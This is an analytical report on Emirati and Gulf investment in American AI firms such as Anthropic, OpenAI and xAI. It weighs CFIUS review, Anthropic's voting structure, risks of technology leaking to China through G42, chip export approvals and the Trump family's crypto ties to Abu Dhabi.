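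In an October 2026 letter, the UAE's ambassador put the country's American spending and investment in the hundreds of billions of dollars. He gave dollar figures for the projects he listed but did not show how they added up to that total (EconoTimes, 2026). A month later, during the Abu Dhabi Investment Forum, the UAE cited $1 trillion in American investments (Fitzgerald, 2026). That figure is more plausible as the value of everything Emirati investors own in the United States than as new investment. None of these figures shows how much money has arrived because of the pledges.

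### MGX's stakes

The UAE credits much of its AI investment in America to MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed company. Its founding partners are Mubadala, one of the emirate's sovereign wealth funds, and the AI company G42. MGX has backed three competing developers of AI models. The table draws mainly on *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) and gives the total size of each funding round, not MGX's contribution.

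| Company | Size of the whole round | MGX's role |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | $20 billion | Participant |
| Anthropic | $30 billion, at a $380 billion valuation | Co-lead, already a shareholder |
| OpenAI | $122 billion | Co-lead, in its fifth follow-on investment |
| Anthropic | $65 billion, at a $965 billion valuation | Participant |
| Databricks | $5 billion, at a $190 billion valuation | Participant |
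| Anthropic | $81.3 billion share listing, November 2026 | Added to its stake |

MGX made its 2026 investment in xAI shortly before xAI became part of SpaceX that February. MGX also holds SpaceX shares. Its other American assets include Aligned Data Centers, which it bought with partners before committing a further $5 billion to the company's expansion.

The rounds in the table add up to more than $320 billion. MGX, the Emirati investor, raised $49 billion for its first fund, less than a sixth of that total, and the fund has invested in 14 companies. MGX may also have invested other money, but MGX can't have supplied most of the total. Its role as co-leader of OpenAI's $122 billion round is therefore a poor guide to how much of the company it owns.

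MGX raised $49 billion through its AI-focused fund, $4 billion more than it had aimed for. Zawya's *Abu Dhabi's MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund* reports that MGX is aiming for more than $100 billion in assets. *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) reports that this was the first time Abu Dhabi had relied on outside investors. Their involvement complicates any test of distance from China, because officials would have to examine those investors as well as Abu Dhabi's own ties. The Treasury's draft questionnaire for known investors includes questions about limited partners.

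Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised another $26 billion in a private placement, according to *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026), published by the Chinese business outlet 界面 (Jiemian). The shares closed at $97.17 that day, and a spokesperson for the Abu Dhabi AI investor MGX told Bloomberg that MGX had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion.

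That gain gives a rough minimum for MGX's holding, because a stake's value includes both the profit and what the investor paid. MGX therefore held more than $20 billion of Anthropic shares, or more than about 206 million shares at the closing price. A $20 billion stake would be 2 percent of a company worth $1 trillion.

### Other Gulf holders

Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, took part in the same Anthropic round as MGX, in which the company raised $65 billion from all investors combined. Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* indicates that the fund was already a shareholder.

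Some Gulf stakes belong to private investors. Hussain Sajwani, the chairman of the Dubai property company DAMAC, bought Anthropic shares for $50 million in 2024 from FTX, the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange. He now values them at about $3 billion, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*. The CFIUS filing rule for state-owned investors would not apply to a private buyer like him, though the other rules would.

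The venture capital arm of Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, had to give up its stake in an American AI chip start-up in 2023. The Saudi AI plans from Trump's visit were mainly to build data centres, and included no purchase of shares in an American model developer.

### Who controls the votes at Anthropic

A large shareholding gives a Gulf fund little power over Anthropic. In August 2026, Weinberg and Pau (2026), in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, reported that the company was preparing shares with extra votes for its co-founders. The public filing followed on 26 October. Fortune (October 2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*, describes two layers of control:

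- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board.
- A single share, held through a company belonging to the seven co-founders, carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else.

The founders lose their control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, although it can be amended.

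This makes it very unlikely that a Gulf fund could control Anthropic by buying shares. It also makes the 25 percent threshold for mandatory CFIUS filing harder to reach. On matters where the founders' share carries 50.1 percent of the vote, a fund would need about half of the remaining votes to reach 25 percent. MGX is far below that. At the $965 billion valuation, a quarter of Anthropic would have been worth about $240 billion, almost five times the size of MGX's fund.

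A stake can be too small to influence the company and still not count as passive under the memorandum, which excludes shares with any vote. The founders' 50.1 percent leaves 49.9 percent for other shareholders, so ordinary Anthropic shares presumably carry votes. If MGX's shares carry votes, its stake is not the passive investment that the memorandum welcomes from all investors, and the standard of verifiable distance from China could in principle apply. CFIUS could still lack the power to review the stake if the shares carry no rights other than votes.

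Rights other than voting matter more to CFIUS. An investor with 1 percent of the shares could have a contract giving it a board observer or access to nonpublic technical information, and the voting structure would not prevent either. A listed company has to name its directors, so a board seat for MGX would be visible, but a side agreement about information might be much harder to spot. Anthropic's structure also isn't evidence of the terms MGX got at OpenAI or xAI. Leading a round often gives an investor more bargaining power, but it doesn't prove that the investor got any particular right.

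### Whether CFIUS reviewed the deals

Because CFIUS filings are confidential, outsiders normally learn of a review only if a party discloses it or someone leaks it. Varghese does not mention CFIUS in describing MGX's deals, but that is not evidence of whether a review took place. The committee may have cleared a deal in private, or MGX's stake may carry no rights that would allow a review. MGX may also have acquired reviewable rights, had no duty to file and chosen not to, in which case CFIUS could still open a review years later.

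Under the rules, filing with CFIUS was probably voluntary for MGX's Anthropic stake, unless the stake came with one of the listed rights. If it did, the duty to file would depend on whether Anthropic needed an export licence to send its critical technology to MGX. In July 2026 the Commerce Department let some Emirati government bodies and companies receive certain controlled technology without individual licences. This could also remove the duty to file for investors that qualify.

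## Security objections to Gulf capital and the replies

Critics of Gulf investment in American AI fear that it will help technology reach China, that AI companies will defer to the governments that fund them, and that Washington will loosen its chip controls in return for the money. Democrats in Congress also object to an Emirati stake in the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. Most of the evidence concerns the UAE, and much of it concerns G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company that co-founded MGX.

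### Leakage to China

The argument about leakage has three premises:

1. Gulf investors have Chinese partners.
2. A stake in an American AI company, or a partnership with one, gives them access to its technology.
3. They could pass that technology on to China, deliberately or through carelessness.

In January 2024, Mike Gallagher, a Republican who then chaired the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 on the Entity List. The committee's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024) alleges that G42 had extensive business relationships with Chinese military companies, state-owned entities and intelligence services.

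The first premise is well supported. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, has chaired G42 since 2021. The Washington Institute, which studies American policy in the Middle East, reports that G42 worked with the Chinese company BGI Genomics on virus detection during the pandemic. The two partnered again in 2023 on the Emirati genome programme, although the Pentagon had blacklisted BGI in 2021. G42 also worked with China's Sinopharm on vaccines and held an estimated $100 million stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

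In February 2024, after months of quiet American pressure, G42 announced that its investment arm had sold all its Chinese holdings. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company "cannot work with both sides". G42 had also signalled that it was willing to replace hardware from Huawei and other Chinese suppliers, according to The Circuit's *Second Thoughts* (2024).

It is unclear how completely G42 withdrew from China. *American National Security For Sale*, a staff report by Senate Banking Democrats that relies on press coverage, cites a July 2024 Bloomberg article about Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, taking on G42's China fund. If that is right, the holdings left G42 but stayed in Abu Dhabi. The Republican chairmen Michael McCaul and John Moolenaar also raised concerns. In a letter published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee in 2024, they wrote that G42 and its affiliates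 still had active ties to Chinese-linked entities, including some that worked to evade American sanctions and export controls.

The most serious allegation concerns the third premise. The Senate Democrats write that American intelligence officials reportedly caught G42 providing American technology that China used to improve its missiles. The public can't check the intelligence, but the headline of the Financial Times article the Democrats cite refers to "UAE technology". If the technology was Emirati, the case would show that G42 was willing to help China's military, but not that it had leaked American secrets.

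Gulf governments have not cut ties with Beijing. In June 2025 Dent noted that Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi had signed agreements with China in the previous six months, covering fields including technology, green energy and health. The Emirati telecoms company Etisalat had hired Huawei to build 5G towers in 2019. In 2021 American officials revealed that China was building a military facility at Abu Dhabi's Khalifa Port, a few miles from American forces at al-Dhafra Air Base. Abu Dhabi insisted that the facility was civilian and said it had stopped the work.

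Defenders of Gulf investment can answer the second premise by pointing out that a passive stake gives no access to a model's code or its weights (the numbers that make it work). This is a good answer if the stake is truly passive. The allegations about G42 concern partnerships, hardware and technical cooperation, not the rights of a small shareholder. But G42 also buys American chips and builds data centres, and those activities give it access to technology regardless of what shares MGX holds.

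Another reply is that the United States can impose conditions and enforce them. The Washington Institute treats G42's divestment as a model because American officials raised specific concerns about one company and it changed its behaviour. Even so, its analysts thought divestment alone was unlikely to settle American concerns and called for continuous monitoring. The transfer to Lunate illustrates the problem, since a condition that binds one company may only move the assets to another.

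CFIUS has cleared at least one G42 investment, a stake in the American AI chip maker Cerebras. The review delayed Cerebras's plans to go public, and the company announced the clearance on 31 March 2025, about five weeks after Trump signed the memorandum. G42's history with China therefore did not rule out approval, though the clearance does not show how CFIUS weighed that history.

Finally, refusing Gulf money might push the Gulf states toward China. Gina Raimondo, Biden's Commerce Secretary, said that a 2024 deal between Microsoft and G42 was partly meant to bring the UAE out of China's "camp". Dent warns that the Gulf states could turn to China if Washington fails to follow through on its deals. People who make this argument accept some risk of leakage to avoid a worse outcome. The argument is more convincing for chips than for shares, because a country that can't buy Nvidia's chips may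 well buy Huawei's, while a fund that can't buy Anthropic shares can still buy thousands of other American stocks.

American engagement has also not made the UAE choose a side. An adviser to its president said in 2022 that the country had no interest in choosing between great powers. McCaul and Moolenaar noted that the president reportedly discussed AI cooperation in Beijing in 2024, months after G42 announced its divestment.

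### Influence without formal rights

An AI company that needs an authoritarian state's money, and expects to need more, might defer to that state even if the state has no vote, board seat or technical access. CFIUS is poorly placed to stop this because its power over small stakes depends on the investor's formal rights.

In *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, Biddle (2026) accuses Anthropic of a double standard. In May 2026 the company published a policy paper arguing that democracies must lead in AI, and warned of repression by "authoritarian governments like the Chinese Communist Party". The paper did not mention that Abu Dhabi, which Biddle describes as a repressive dictatorship, owns part of Anthropic.

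In a July 2025 Slack message to staff, which WIRED obtained, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei acknowledged that taking money from the UAE and Qatar would "enrich dictators", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. He called this "a real downside", but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, calls the decision an ethical reversal because the company had previously opposed taking money from authoritarian regimes.

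Amodei's reply is candid, but it mainly addresses the charge of enriching dictators. It does little to rebut the worry about influence and may even strengthen it, because if Anthropic needed the money badly enough to accept the downside, it depended on Gulf investors to some extent.

That dependence has probably weakened since Anthropic listed on the stock market, because the company can now sell shares to almost anyone. If MGX threatened to stay out of a future share sale, other investors could take its place. MGX could still push the price down by selling its shares, but it would then get less money for them.

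Biddle's evidence of influence is also weak. Companies rarely draw attention to awkward shareholders, so Anthropic might have left Abu Dhabi out of its paper even if Abu Dhabi had no influence. A decision that went against Anthropic's stated principles and pleased Abu Dhabi would be much stronger evidence.

The Gulf states may have more leverage over AI companies as hosts and customers than as investors. Data centres take years to build and are hard to move, so a company that relies on computing power in Abu Dhabi would have good reason to avoid offending the government there.

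### Investment in return for chips

The UAE promised to invest in the United States while seeking advanced American chips and a large data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The worry is that officials who want to announce big investments will accept weaker security terms to get them. Dent warns that purely transactional diplomacy could put sensitive American technology at risk.

The order of events in 2025 supports this concern. On 13 May the Commerce Department rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have capped the UAE's chip imports. The next day, according to the Senate Democrats, the two governments reached a preliminary agreement on 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. But in late June, Dent cited reports that American officials had still not decided what security conditions the exports would require or how to enforce them.

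The Commerce Department has since approved exports in two main steps.

| Date | What the United States allowed | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips for G42 | About a third of G42's planned yearly share |
| July 2026 | AI chips without a licence for UAE government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies | Approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless the department acts |

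Hancock (2026) reports in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* that the November decision also authorised exports to Humain, the Saudi AI company. The July rule covers only the UAE.

The July rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), requires G42 and Core42 to "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their approval. It does not define what becoming a U.S. company would take. A few days after the rule took effect, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors.

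If G42 became American, the outbound investment rules would apply to it, and it could no longer invest freely in Chinese AI companies. This would be a much firmer guarantee than its 2024 promise to divest, but the rules would not bind MGX or Lunate unless G42 controlled them.

MGX got less from the July rule than G42 did. Approval for government agencies does not extend to state-owned corporations, and MGX is not on the list of approved companies. The Commerce Department says only that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications for chips and servers involving MGX. Even with the rule, MGX may still have to notify CFIUS of a stake that comes with access to licensed technology. Two of the AI developers that MGX backs, OpenAI and xAI, are on the list of approved American companies, while Anthropic is not.

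The administration answers the bargaining objection by saying that it kept adequate controls. Licence-free chips can go only to approved recipients, and the usual restrictions on dangerous uses and users still apply. The department also has an export control officer in the UAE. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, calls some of the commentary on the rule "inaccurate" and defends the rule as good for security in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026), though his company is one of the main beneficiaries.

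These controls answer part of the objection, but the Commerce Department's own explanation of the July rule supports critics who link money and chips. The department cited Emirati direct investment in the United States "valued at over $1 trillion", though that total is probably too high for direct investment alone.

Other motives may have mattered as much. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* describes the licence-free access as recognition of Emirati help in the war with Iran. Bargaining also need not harm security, because the American government can ask for concessions in return for chips, such as the condition that G42 become American.

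EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported in late October 2026 that Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster on the campus, was due to start operating its first 200 megawatts that year.

Some members of Congress want tighter controls on chips. In November 2026, after Jensen Huang left Nvidia, the Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer urged Congress to pass a set of chip-control bills. Moolenaar, who now chairs the House committee on China, wanted export controls in the annual defence bill. In 2024, Marco Rubio criticised Biden's Commerce Department for failing to safeguard advanced American technology in its dealings with the UAE. He became Trump's Secretary of State in 2025, and under the July rule Commerce consults the Secretary of State before approving more Emirati companies.

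### Emirati money in the Trump family's crypto business

Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, an investment vehicle backed by Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for $500 million. The Wall Street Journal revealed the deal a year later. The Senate Democrats, citing its reporting, put the upfront payments at at least $187 million for Trump family entities and $31 million for the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy to the Middle East. Peng Xiao and G42's general counsel then joined World Liberty's board.

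In May 2025 World Liberty announced that MGX would use USD1, World Liberty's digital dollar, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The issuer of such a currency can earn interest on the dollars that back it. The senators cite a Bloomberg estimate that this interest could reach $80 million a year, with about $30 million going to the Trump family.

The objection is that Trump's family profits from a business partly owned by an Emirati official while Trump's administration decides how strictly to treat that official's companies. The Senate Democrats list ten decisions favouring the UAE since the deal, including the Cerebras clearance, the chip exports and the Known Investor pilot, which the Treasury announced less than a week after the Binance deal. The senators say this raises the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme.

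White House spokesperson Anna Kelly told Fortune (2026) that Trump's assets are in a trust managed by his children and that "there are no conflicts of interest." World Liberty called any connection between the investment and the chip decisions "100% false". Trump's son Eric had signed the agreement, but according to The Block's *President Trump says he was unaware of $500 million UAE investment*, Trump said he had not known about the investment and that his sons were handling the company.

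No one making these replies disputes that the investment took place. Putting the assets in a trust run by Trump's children changes who manages them, but the family still profits. Trump's ignorance of the deal would be a better defence for decisions he made before the news came out, but it can't apply to the July 2026 chip rule, which came more than five months later.

The evidence that the money changed policy is circumstantial, and some of the ten decisions have other plausible explanations. The Biden-era chip rule applied to many countries, so its repeal was not a favour to the UAE alone. Biden had also courted the UAE, naming it a Major Defense Partner in September 2024. But CFIUS's confidentiality makes it hard for the administration to prove that it treated Emirati investors like anyone else. Officials who work for the president also assess an investor's distance from China, which is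 partly a matter of judgement.

Congressional Democrats have opened inquiries but lack a majority in either chamber. In *Professionalized Corruption* (2026), an interim staff analysis, House Oversight Democrats promise further investigation of the link between Trump's private interests and official actions. IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026) reported renewed scrutiny in late November, and the inquiries could become more forceful in January 2027, when the new Congress meets and Democrats will control the committees and their subpoena power.

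### Whether different treatment is consistent

The administration's case for treating Gulf and Chinese money differently rests on the two governments' aims. In the memorandum, Trump argues that China uses investment to obtain American technology, while money from allies helps build AI and other industries in America. The July 2026 rule makes the case for the UAE in more detail:

- The UAE has worked with the United States for decades against Iran and its allies Hamas, Hezbollah and the Houthis, and played "a key role" in the recent American campaign against Iran.
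- It is America's largest trading partner in the Middle East, a global logistics hub, and a base for American companies in the region.
- Its investments benefit American AI, aviation, metals and energy.
- It has built its own system of export controls and works with American officials to stop smugglers from diverting sensitive goods.

Jacob Helberg, the administration's senior official for economic diplomacy, has also cited an Emirati investment as an example of how such money can help American technology companies, according to Al Bayan's *كيف حول الاستثمار الإماراتي شركة خاسرة إلى جوهرة تكنولوجية في أمريكا؟* (2026).

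Treating Gulf and Chinese capital differently is consistent with the leakage objection, which depends on China being a military rival. A Chinese state fund could give what it learns directly to Beijing, whereas a Gulf fund would first have to pass it on, and has reasons not to. The risk from Gulf funds is smaller and varies with each fund's ties to China, so it makes sense to ease restrictions as those ties weaken.

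But most of the administration's reasons concern a country's friendship with the United States rather than its distance from China, and a country can help fight Iran while still sharing technology with Beijing. The July rule's stated reasons mention Iran, Hamas, Hezbollah and the Houthis, but never China. Only the point about export controls directly addresses the risk of technology leakage.

The administration has also relaxed its position on China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip exports to China to case-by-case review. A small risk of leakage through Abu Dhabi is harder to object to when the government is considering licences for direct sales to China, although the risk depends on which chips are involved.

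The other objections apply to any rich government, whether or not it is a military rival. Such a government could gain influence over a company that needs its money, trade investment for policy concessions, or put money into a president's family business. If these are good reasons to distrust Chinese state money, they are equally good reasons to distrust Emirati money. They may matter more in the Emirati case, because the UAE is allowed to buy into the leading AI companies and China mostly isn't.

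The administration can avoid some of this inconsistency because the memorandum sorts investors by their ties to adversaries, not by whether their governments are democratic. Anthropic has more difficulty avoiding it because it argues that authoritarian governments in general should not lead in AI. It therefore needs a different justification for making an exception for Abu Dhabi, and the one Amodei gave his staff was commercial.
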